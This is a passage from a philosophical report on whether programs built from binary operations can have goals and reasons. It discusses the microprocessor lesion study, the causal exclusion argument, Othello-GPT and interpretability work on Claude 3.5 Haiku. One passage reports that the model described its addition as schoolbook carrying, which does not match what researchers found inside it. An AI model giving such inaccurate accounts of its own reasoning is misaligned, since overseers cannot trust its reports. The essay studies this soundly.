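Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran such a test on a chip that engineers understand at every level, using the methods that neuroscientists use on brains. If the methods worked, they should have led to something like the textbook account, in which the chip repeatedly reads an instruction, decodes it, and then changes its stored numbers or exchanges data with the outside. It does arithmetic with adders built from gates.

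The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project had stripped off its casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between all 3,510 visible transistors. The resulting simulation tracks every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording used it to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the games only started up.

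Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip, one transistor at a time. They forced each transistor permanently on, which is a little different from removing it, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
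| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These add up to 3,511, so one of the published numbers is probably off by one.)

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording call the result "grossly misleading" because it could suggest that some of the transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. The pattern would be unlikely to carry over to other games.

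The paper's other methods produced similarly puzzling results. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel, much as some neurons respond to brightness, but none of the five in the paper had a direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence each other found some real connections but missed an obvious one in the game Pitfall, from the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, to the registers, which hold other numbers. An analysis of all the transistors together correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, but this falls far short of explaining how the chip works.

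Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, so they blamed the failure on their methods and their choice of task. Starting a game uses many circuits at once, and damage to very different circuits can have the same effect. Damaging transistors would have told them more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, for example by having it repeat the same sum. A theory would have helped most, because if they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them.

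The simulation is a complete low-level account of the chip, and it predicts the state of every transistor. Better methods would probably have found the explanation in the same data, as a defender of the Redundancy premise could point out. But that explanation would describe instructions, registers and sums, so the list of transistor states did leave something to explain. The experiment offers less support for describing a machine in terms of goals and reasons, because an adder has neither, and a machine can need a higher-level description that doesn't include them.

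Nobody has a textbook account of what the circuits in a language model do, because training shaped them. Researchers can still run more informative tests than damaging parts at random. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should favour "are" over "is", because the subject is "keys". Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which a model got worse at matching verbs to subjects after researchers erased information about singular and plural from its internal activity. This result is easier to interpret than the Donkey Kong one, because the researchers tested one ability and had a specific idea of what it depended on. However, a network's circuits usually match a simple algorithm only approximately.

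### "Just" a next-token predictor

People who say that a language model "just predicts the next token" usually give a short lower-level description rather than a gate-by-gate account, and conclude that the higher-level description must be false. This report has already discussed the redescription fallacy as a mistake about token prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defines it more broadly, as arguing that a system can't model some mental ability because its operations can also be explained in less abstract, more deflationary terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could never produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The paper's examples of deflationary terms include statistical calculations and linear algebra, and binary operations fit just as well.

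The inference would be valid if the critic also had evidence that no system of that kind could have the ability. Such evidence sometimes exists, as in computer scientists' proofs that transformers can't solve certain problems without changes to their design or to the way they run. But those proofs depend on details of the transformer. Being binary is too general a property to establish such a limit, because other binary programs may solve the problems that a transformer can't.

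Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why people who say a model just predicts tokens don't go further and say it just crunches numbers, since there is only arithmetic inside it. They are too optimistic in thinking that nobody is tempted to say this. "It's just matrix multiplication" is a common remark, and the argument from binary operations relies on an even lower-level description. Their question is a problem for that argument too. If lower-level descriptions made higher-level ones redundant, gates would make arithmetic redundant, and voltages would make zeros and ones redundant. Someone who says that a computer is really zeros and ones has already accepted one description above the physics, and needs a reason to reject the others.

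Grzankowski and colleagues answer their own question by looking at function. They argue that a model is rightly called a token predictor because its training rewarded it for predicting tokens. Later training rewards it for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same standard it becomes a question answerer as well. They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to redesign it for children. WD-40, by contrast, is in their view still only a product for displacing water, because its makers never reworked it as a lubricant. But people do use WD-40 to lubricate squeaky hinges, and a critic could fairly say that what a thing does depends on more than its design history.

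Their argument from explanation doesn't need a theory of function. Suppose one system is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first can tell you about pitchers of the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. "It's all ones and zeros" can't explain it either, because that is true of every program on every digital computer. A complete record of the gates would differ between the two systems, but the text each was trained on better explains why the first can't help with eggs. That explanation is at a higher level than the gates but still doesn't mention reasoning, so this argument alone doesn't show that either system reasons.

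The paper quotes Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, as a clear example of the view it attacks. He had written that many tasks that demand intelligence in people can be "reduced to next-token prediction". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replies that he never meant to take a reductionist position, and that "cast as" would have been better than "reduced to". You can cast translation as token prediction by giving a model an English sentence followed by "In French, this is", but it doesn't follow that translation is nothing more than token prediction.

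Shanahan says his point was about when words like "belief" are appropriate. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot does behave, but it can't walk over to a pot and check it for water, and he thinks that changing what you do after finding something out is central to belief. He sees less need for caution about such words as a system gains image input, tools such as web search, and finally a body, real or simulated. All of these systems could use the same kind of token prediction, so for Shanahan the low-level description doesn't settle whether "belief" is the right word, although he still wants people to remember how differently from humans these systems work.

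Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the label "Justaism", which they credit to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A Justaist dismisses a model as "just" something simple, such as "just a next-token predictor", without saying, or without showing, which crucial ability it lacks. Hussain and colleagues reply that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, so by the same logic people are "just next-child producers". Their comparison shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. But evolution, with the same objective, also produced organisms that don't think, such as moss, so the comparison doesn't show that token prediction has produced a system that thinks.

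The other version of the objection is "it's just a machine". This is valid if thinking is human by definition, but Hussain and colleagues consider that definition unhelpful, because biologists have learned a lot by applying words once reserved for humans to other animals. A milder version is that claims of machine thought need strong evidence, because people readily see thought in even very simple programs. Hussain and colleagues agree that this is a real danger, and add that people also tend to think their own minds are too special to compare with anything else.

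Hussain and colleagues exempt critics from the charge of Justaism if they say what is missing, including those who argue that the form of symbols can't supply their meaning. So "it's only ones and zeros" is Justaism if the speaker gives no further argument, such as a defense of the Syntax premise.

### When a debunking explanation succeeds

Sometimes a less flattering explanation really is the right one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give two tests for an explanation that is supposed to make talk of a model's mind unnecessary:

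- Competition: accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the mental one.
- Better Explanation: the debunking explanation is better than the mental one, for example because it assumes fewer things.

Low-level explanations often fail the Competition test. Most people think a person can reach for a glass because she is thirsty and also because certain neurons fired. As with the Composition premise, a critic who thinks matrix multiplication rules out reasoning has to explain why neurons don't. It is also hard to argue that token prediction excludes reasoning, because some predictions are reasoning tasks. A model could correctly complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by drawing the conclusion or by recalling a memorised sentence, and "predicts tokens" describes both.

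On the Better Explanation test, debunkers usually argue that their explanations are simpler because they don't posit minds. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides the matter only when the explanations are otherwise equally good. They use the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally hides an object, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. If a model succeeds because it can keep track of what other people believe, it should succeed at other tasks that need the same ability. The explanation that it predicts tokens gives no reason to expect this and would fit failure just as well.

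They go too far when they make the same complaint about matrix multiplication. Saying "it's just matrix multiplication" doesn't help us predict anything in particular, but doing the multiplication with the model's actual weights gives the exact probability of every token. Like the chip simulation, the calculation doesn't explain in general which tasks the model can do or why.

A model's reports of experience are a better case for the debunker. If a model writes that it feels lonely, we know that its training text contained many people's descriptions of loneliness. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that this plausibly explains the report completely and competes with the explanation that the model is conscious. They don't say whether it also passes the Better Explanation test, but it arguably does. A model with no experiences would probably learn to write such sentences too, so they are weak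 evidence of experience, though this doesn't show that the model has none.

Explaining how a system reached an answer can also debunk a particular claim that it reasoned. In an old riddle, a crash kills a boy's father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some language models kept giving this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. They probably matched the question to the familiar riddle rather than working out the answer. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although it was Noah's Ark. Such a failure is evidence that the person or model didn't reason on that occasion, but much weaker evidence that they can't reason at all.

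In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers don't count such a machine as intelligent, however well it talks. The noughts and crosses program with a table is a small version of Block's machine. Once we know that the program looks up its moves, we should stop saying that it works them out, although we can still predict them from its goal.

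The debunking explanations in these cases don't depend on the gates. They appeal to human text, a remembered riddle or a table of replies, and a program that searched for its moves would run on the same kind of gates as one that looked them up. So a person who doubts that a model reasons should ask which algorithm it uses. The answer may be disappointing, and even an encouraging one might not establish reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only a cautious use of words like "belief" and "desire" for language models, and they say that rational deliberation, moral agency and consciousness may require considerably more.

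A defender of the Redundancy premise can also argue from causation that gates and reasons compete. If the gates are enough to produce every output, a reason seems to have nothing left to cause.

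## Whether goals and reasons in a program cause anything

The best-known form of this argument is about brains. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used it against non-reductive physicalism, which combines three claims: mental states are not identical to physical states, they depend completely on physical states, and they still cause what people do. Kim argued that the third claim cannot be true if the first two are. If he was right, the same reasoning seems to apply even more easily to a computer, because engineers already know which voltages produce its output.

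### The exclusion argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets the problem out as four principles, each plausible until you see the other three:

1. Some events have mental causes. Jennie eats a peach because she wants one.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Signals in Jennie's nerves are enough to make her arm move.
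3. Mental causes are distinct from physical causes. Jennie's wanting a peach is not the same thing as anything in her nerves or brain.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish.

Jennie's wanting a peach depends on her brain, so the wanting and the nerve signals aren't independent of each other, as the lightning and the match are. The exception in (4) therefore doesn't apply. The signals are a sufficient cause, which leaves nothing for the wanting to cause.

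For a computer we can use a simpler example. A heating controller stores a target temperature as eight bits, and its program turns the heater on whenever the target is higher than the thermometer reading. The target is 20 degrees, or 00010100 in binary, and the room is at 18, so the heater comes on. A stored target is much less than a goal of the kind people have, but if the argument works against goals it should work against targets too:

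1. The heater came on because the target was above the room temperature.
2. The voltages in the chip were sufficient to turn the heater on.
3. Having a target above 18 is not the same thing as having any particular pattern of voltages, because many other patterns would also store a target above 18.
4. The heater's coming on had only one sufficient cause.

If (2), (3) and (4) are true, (1) is false. Premise (2) is even better supported for a chip than for a brain. Philosophers defend it for brains by appealing to conservation laws and the success of neuroscience, whereas chip designers work hard to ensure that only the voltages affect the result. Premise (3) restates multiple realisation. The argument therefore depends mostly on (4).

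Kim and others give several arguments for (4). If every action had two sufficient causes, that would be a massive coincidence, as if every fire were started by lightning and a dropped match at the same moment. They also argue that it is simpler to posit one sufficient cause than two. And if causing an event means producing it, one sufficient cause leaves nothing for a second to produce.

The argument from coincidence is weak here. The controller has its target by storing certain bits, so it needs no further explanation that the target and those bits regularly occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the example of Gus, who steps on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both cause her discomfort, and this is no coincidence. The argument about production is more serious, and it depends on what causation is.

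If the exclusion argument showed that grounds never cause conclusions, nobody would ever have reasoned. People would be in the same position as a machine that, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, prints syllogisms at random. After a million invalid ones, it prints that humans are animals, animals are mortal, and therefore humans are mortal. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the machine did not print it because of them.

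As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument applies to any multiply realisable property, mental or not. Bits are multiply realisable, so anyone who uses the argument to deny that goals are causes must also deny that zeros and ones are. Some philosophers think a principle must be mistaken if it implies that earthquakes and genes cause nothing. Others reply that we can't take the causal powers of such things for granted, and that someone still has to explain how a higher-level property could cause anything.

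Kim himself rejected (3) where he could. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he held that we identify beliefs and desires by their causal role, and that each instance of one is the physical state that plays that role. He made an exception for how experiences feel, which he thought could not be reduced this way. On this view, if a program has a goal, the goal is a state of the computer's circuits and causes whatever that state causes. A drawback is that what we call the same goal in two differently built machines is really two different states.

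This matters for the Redundancy premise. Even if the exclusion argument is sound, it shows only that we must either identify goals with physical states or deny that they cause anything. Someone who says that a program's goal is "really just bits" is identifying the goal with a physical state, and since the bits cause things, so does the goal.

### A pigeon that pecks at red

Most critics of (4) prefer to treat goals and bits as distinct and count both as causes. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave them their favourite example in "Mental Causation" (1992). A pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour was sufficient, since everything scarlet is red, so (4) would rule out redness as a cause. But the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, and saying that she pecked because the target was scarlet might suggest that other reds wouldn't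 work. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should be specific enough to bring the effect about but include no irrelevant detail.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), turn this idea into a test. The presence of C makes a difference to the presence of E if two conditions hold:

- in every relevantly similar situation where C is present, E is present;
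- in every relevantly similar situation where C is absent, E is absent.

Redness passes both. Being scarlet fails the second, because the pigeon also pecks at targets that are red but not scarlet.

The heating controller works in the same way. Having a target above 18 passes both conditions, provided the room stays at 18 and nothing is broken. Having exactly the bits 00010100 passes the first condition, because those bits are enough to turn the heater on, but fails the second, because changing them would not necessarily keep it off. Flipping one bit at a time gives targets of 148, 84, 52, 4, 28, 16, 22 and 21, and the heater still comes on for the six that are above 18.

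List and Menzies also use a real experiment, taken from the philosopher James Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. From the average firing rates, their program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate. If a monkey would still have reached for the same target after a slightly different sequence, its intention made the difference to the action, rather than that exact sequence.

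This doesn't always favour the higher level. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, crimson would make the difference and redness wouldn't. Similarly, if a lock opens for only one password, its opening depends on the exact bits, and the fact that somebody typed eight characters doesn't explain why it opened. List and Menzies also prove that both levels can make a difference at once, when even a small change in how the higher-level state is built would remove the effect. Which of these holds depends on the system, so we can't settle this by thinking about the word "cause".

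However, their result has the odd implication that the exact bits in the controller's memory did not cause the heater to come on. Critics say this conflicts with (2), because it makes the physical state a sufficient condition but not a cause. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober made a related objection using a function that gives 6 for an input of either 3 or 22. If you put in 3 and get 6, surely the 3 caused the 6, even though 22 would have given the same output.

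Woodward accepts this objection in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. "She pecked because it was coloured" is false, because she wouldn't peck at blue. "She pecked because it was scarlet" is true but omits the useful fact that other reds would have worked. This seems a better view than List and Menzies's. The exact bits and the target both caused the heater to come on, but citing the target gives more information about what would have kept it off. Neither cause excludes the other, so (4) is false.

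### Whether this changes the meaning of "cause"

Kim replied that by causation he meant "generation, or effective production and determination", which he considered stronger than mere dependence of one thing on another. In this sense a cause pushes, pulls or passes on energy. The pigeon example shows at most that pecking depends on redness, and a critic can call this "causation lite".

One of Kim's examples shows why he thought dependence was not enough for causation. A knife casts a shadow as it cuts a gash in a screen. If the shadow had not been there, there would have been no gash, because without the shadow there would have been no knife. But the shadow didn't cut the screen. A program's goal may be like the shadow, always present when the program does something but not a cause of what it does.

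On Woodward's account of causation, something is a cause if changing it by an outside intervention would change the effect while other routes to the effect are held fixed. The shadow isn't a cause, because if you remove it by shining a lamp on the screen, the gash is still there. Code comments, which programmers write for other people and the compiler ignores, are like the shadow. If the controller's code contains the comment "keep the room at 20", you can change 20 to 5 in the comment and the room will stay just as warm. If you change the stored target to 5, the heater goes off. So the stored target is a cause and the comment isn't, although both appear to state what the program is for.

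A harder objection is that we can't test the target separately from its bits. To test whether the knife or its shadow does the cutting, we change one and leave the other alone, but any change to the target changes the bits. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2010 that interventions therefore can't show that a mental state causes anything over and above its physical basis. Woodward replies that the rule about holding other things fixed was meant for separate causes, such as the knife and the shadow, and makes no sense where one thing depends on the other so tightly that nobody could follow it. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argues that higher-level properties can be causes without being identical to the properties that realise them.

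Woodward's account draws on causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. But the philosopher Alexander Gebharter has argued that the theory of these networks vindicates Kim, as *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) reports.

Critics also object to Kim's notion of production. List and Menzies complain that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose idea of causation he borrowed, explains what production is. It can't just mean sufficiency, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant but isn't the reason he doesn't get pregnant. Other critics say that production plays no role in contemporary physics, which is awkward for an argument that is supposed to respect physics. Raatikainen (2018) argues in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* that the exclusion argument and its premises don't fit well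 with any systematic view of causation.

Suppose Kim's supporters can say what production is, and that only the electric charges in a chip produce anything. Then goals produce nothing, but neither do lines of code, bits, or the fact that two inputs are equal. Engineers who want to change a program's output, and anyone asking why it did one thing rather than another, need to know what makes a difference to what the program does. The completeness of the physical account doesn't stop a goal from being a cause in that sense.

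However, this only shows that a goal could cause something if the program had one. If "having the goal of winning" just means being in whatever state causes winning moves, then the claim that the goal causes the moves is true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a problem for any theory that defines mental states entirely by what they cause. To avoid it, we need to identify the state inside the machine without relying on the behaviour we want to explain, then alter that state and see whether the behaviour changes.

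### Swapping the wires

Causal abstraction is a precise way to do this. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The method starts with two models of the same system. The low-level model contains the wires or the numbers inside the network, and the high-level model contains the steps that researchers think the system carries out. A translation maps each low-level state to the high-level state it stands for.

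The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level one if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, you intervene on the low-level system, let it run, and translate the result upward. In the second, you translate first, make the corresponding intervention on the high-level model, and let that run. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes this as a commuting diagram, the mathematical term for a diagram in which every path between the same two points gives the same result.

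We might suspect that a circuit that adds three numbers computes (*x* + *y*) + *z*, and that a certain bundle of four wires carries *x* + *y*. We can't check this by looking at inputs and outputs, because a circuit that computed *x* + (*y* + *z*) would give the same answer every time.

We run the circuit on 1, 2 and 7 and record the values on the four wires. Then we run it on 4, 5 and 6. Normally the answer would be 15, but halfway through we overwrite the four wires with the values from the first run and let the circuit finish.

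| Run | Four wires | *z* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 | 0011 (3) | 0111 (7) | 1010 (10) |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1001 (9) | 0110 (6) | 1111 (15) |
| 4, 5, 6 with wires from the first run | 0011 (3) | 0110 (6) | 1001 (9) |

The high-level model also predicts 9 when we set *x* + *y* to 3 and leave *z* at 6. If the circuit had computed *y* + *z* first, the four wires would have carried 2 + 7 = 9 from the first run, and the output would have been 4 + 9 = 13. An output of 9 is therefore evidence that the wires carry *x* + *y* and that the circuit uses them as that sum. To establish that the abstraction holds, we would have to get the right answer for every such swap.

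In practice, Baumgartner's demand would require changing the sum without changing the voltages, which nobody did here. We changed the voltages, and the output changed as it should when the sum changes. The descriptions in terms of voltages and of the sum agree on what would happen under interventions, and it would be strange to say that the voltages caused the output but that the sum they carried had nothing to do with it.

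The translation must be restricted, because otherwise almost any network would count as carrying out almost any algorithm. A trained network seldom matches a tidy high-level model exactly, so researchers measure how close it comes. A high-level description can also fit the network but fail for the whole system. Simmons gives the example of a language model asked to toss a coin. If the model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49, describing it as a fair coin is nearly right. But if the routine that picks tokens always takes the more probable one, the system will answer "Heads" every time.

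### A board inside a network

Othello-GPT, a small model from 2022, became the standard example of this kind of test. In the board game Othello, a player has to place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in about 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, with no rules and no indication that there was a board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times.

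To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, small separate networks that read a fact off another network's internal activity. The probes got the state of a square wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. However, Millière and Buckner point out that this kind of decoding is only correlational. It shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it, just as the controller doesn't use the comment in its code.

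So the researchers adjusted the network's activity partway through a game until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and then let the network continue. If the network used the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors by that standard from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of tests, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, even though the altered boards were positions that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have remembered what to do in them from its training games.

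This is strong evidence that the network represented the board and that the representation affected its output. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager later examined how the network worked out the colours of the discs. They found many local rules, roughly of the form "if the last move was on this square and those two squares next to it are occupied, the discs on them have changed colour", but no single general procedure for tracing lines in every direction. It was still reasonable to say that the network kept track of the board, but not that it applied the rules of Othello the way a person would.

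Othello-GPT also did not try to win. Its training games were random, so a bad move was as good a prediction as a good one. It had something like knowledge of the position but nothing like a goal, and the successful interventions don't change that.

### Rhymes and sums

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to goals. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", units of activity that are easier to interpret than single nodes. One feature might be active for a particular word, another for numbers ending in 6. They used the substitute to trace which features affected which, then tested the results by changing the features in the original model.

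In one test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that predicts one token at a time might instead have selected a rhyme only after writing most of the line.

Again, the interventions matter more than reading the features. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. Across a sample of poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time. The features also affected the earlier words in the line, which changed so that the new ending made sense.

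This is more like a goal than anything in Othello-GPT. A state that stands for a future result existed beforehand and shaped the steps that led to that result. Removing or replacing the state changes the steps, so it passes the test that the comment in the heating program failed. This example also shows that a system that predicts one token at a time can still prepare for a later one.

In the study's other well-known example, the model added 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit features were also active when the model needed the same sum in other settings, such as working out the year in a journal citation.

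When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from text written by people, but it did not match what the researchers found inside the model. So a model's own account of its reasons is poor evidence of what caused its answer, just as a comment in code is poor evidence of what the code does. That doesn't mean the answer had no reasons, because the two routes are a good way of adding and explain the answer better than the model's account does.

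These results call for caution because Anthropic was studying its own product, and the published cases are ones where the method worked. The researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network also leaves out part of what the original model does, so they had to check its results on the original.

A successful intervention can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing a network's activity can alter its output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Such a result is evidence of what could affect the output in the situation the researchers created, but not of what did affect it in an ordinary run. This matters because List and Menzies's conditions apply only to relevantly similar situations, and a network in an artificial state may not be one.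 The rhyme result is less open to this worry, because the "rabbit" feature was active before anyone intervened and suppressing it changed the line.

### From a representation to a goal

These experiments show most clearly that some networks represent things and use the representations. They are weaker evidence about goals, partly because it is easier to say what would count as representing a board than as wanting something. The planned rhyme lasted for one line of verse. The researchers did not show that the same state would produce its result by another route if the first were blocked, or that the model would prefer that result to a competing aim. The model was also responding to a request for a rhyming couplet, so a defender of the Origin premise can say that the goal was the user's.

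A more direct test would be to look for one state that affects many different actions in ways that fit the goal. If such a state gave a chess program the goal of winning, changing it to the goal of losing should change the program's openings, exchanges and endgames, but not its representation of the board. If researchers had to change each kind of move separately, "it has the goal of winning" might still be a useful summary of the program's behavior, but it would not identify a single cause.

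The heating controller passes a simple version of this test. If its target is changed from 20 to 15, it will behave differently in a cold room, a warm room and a room with an open window, in each case as the new target requires. By the standards of Yablo, Woodward, and List and Menzies, the target is a cause, and facts about voltages don't change that. Few people would call the controller an agent for that reason. A defender of the argument from binary operations can therefore give up the Redundancy premise and still ask whether anything in a computer is really about the temperature of a room, or whether people simply interpret it that way.

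## Whether the zeros and ones are in the machine or in our description of it

If the number stored in the heating controller is about the room only because people read it that way, the zeros and ones that make up the number may also be zeros and ones only because people read them that way. The first premise of the argument from binary operations, that everything a computer does consists of binary operations, would then be a fact about how we describe computers, not about what happens inside them.

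### What counts as a zero

A bit on a wire is a range of voltages. In standard transistor-transistor logic (TTL), a family of chips from the 1960s that runs on 5 volts, an input of up to 0.8 volts counts as low and an input of 2.0 volts or more counts as high. Manufacturers don't guarantee how a chip will read inputs in between. Outputs must be at most 0.4 volts for low and at least 2.4 volts for high, so a signal can pick up 0.4 volts of noise on its way to the next gate and still count as the same bit. A wire changing from 0 to 1 passes through the range that counts as neither, so the chip's clock allows time for the voltage to settle before other circuits use it.

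Some bits share a wire or a memory cell with other bits. In much of the flash memory in phones, one cell stores three bits by holding one of eight levels of charge, so it has eight meaningful states rather than two.

Binary is therefore not the bottom level of a computer. Under the bits are voltages, and under the voltages are vast numbers of electrons.

We also choose which voltage to call 1. *When does a control system compute?*, by Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a switch, where up can stand for 0 and down for 1, or the other way round. With logic gates, the choice changes which operation we say the gate performs:

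| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column describes an AND gate and the fourth an OR gate, but both describe the same piece of silicon doing the same thing. Engineers know both conventions and state which one they are using. Some philosophers go much further and conclude that whether something computes at all depends on who is looking at it.

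### A rock that runs a program

John Searle is best known for arguing that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding. In "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990), he added that the formal rules aren't part of the physics. He argued that a voltage is a symbol only once somebody assigns it that role. He said that, on the usual definitions of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall had the same structure as the program.

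Putnam had already proved something similar in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His theorem is that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

A small version of the proof needs only a rock warming in the sun. Over four minutes, the rock passes through four physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4, which all differ slightly. We want to show that it is running a program that alternates between two states, A and B. So we define A as "being in r1 or r3" and B as "being in r2 or r4". The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, exactly as the program requires. Other definitions give other results:

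| Definition | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is r1 or r3, B is r2 or r4 | A | B | A | B |
| A is r1 or r2, B is r3 or r4 | A | A | B | B |
| A is r1 or r4, B is r2 or r3 | A | B | B | A |

Each of the four states can be labelled A or B, so there are 2⁴ = 16 definitions, which together produce every possible sequence. The trick works only if the rock never returns to an earlier state, since r1 and r3 could not have different labels if they were identical. Putnam assumed this on the grounds that ordinary objects are always exposed to changing outside influences.

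He was arguing against functionalism, a view he had once helped to found, which holds that having a mind is a matter of having the right organisation. If every rock has every organisation, then organisation can't distinguish a mind from a rock.

### What the rock would have done

Most people still want to say that a half adder computes and a rock doesn't. David Chalmers explained the difference in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996). A program specifies both the states that a machine actually passes through and what the machine would have done from other states or with other inputs.

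Suppose a half adder has just received 1 and 1 and put out 10. If the second input had been 0, it would have put out 01. Suppose someone claims that the rock has just done the same sum, with r1 as the input and r2 as the output. We can't yet say what the rock would have done with 1 and 0, because no state of the rock stands for that input. We could pick one, see what the rock does next and label the result "01", but the rock would only supply the states, and we would have to do the sum ourselves to know which label to use.

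Chalmers found that this requirement excludes Putnam's rock but not every similar trick. Take an object with a clock (a part that steps reliably from state to state) and a dial (a part that stays in whichever of many positions it starts in). The dial's unused positions can stand for all the runs that didn't happen, so with a clever enough labelling the object satisfies every condition for any automaton without inputs. Chalmers therefore also required the match to hold part by part. Each bit of the computer's state must correspond to a separate part of the machine, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies. In a half adder, for example, the sum digit and the carry are on different wires. A rock is very unlikely to meet all these conditions for a sizable program.

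On an account like this, there is a fact about whether two machines are running the same program. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give the example of bubble sort, a simple method of putting a list in order, which can run on a Mac or on a Lenovo. Merge sort produces the same ordered list but is a different method. If we allowed Putnam's labels, both laptops and the desk would count as running both methods.

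Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account doesn't need an interpreter either. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate digits according to a rule. A state is a digit because of how the rest of the mechanism responds to it. In TTL, 2.1 volts and 3.0 volts are the same digit because the next gate responds to them in the same way. In the rock, r1 and r3 have the same label, but no part of the rock responds to them in the same way.

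This also mostly explains how the same gate can be AND on one convention and OR on the other. On both conventions, its output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. We choose whether to call high "1", just as we choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the pattern of highs and lows doesn't depend on our choice.

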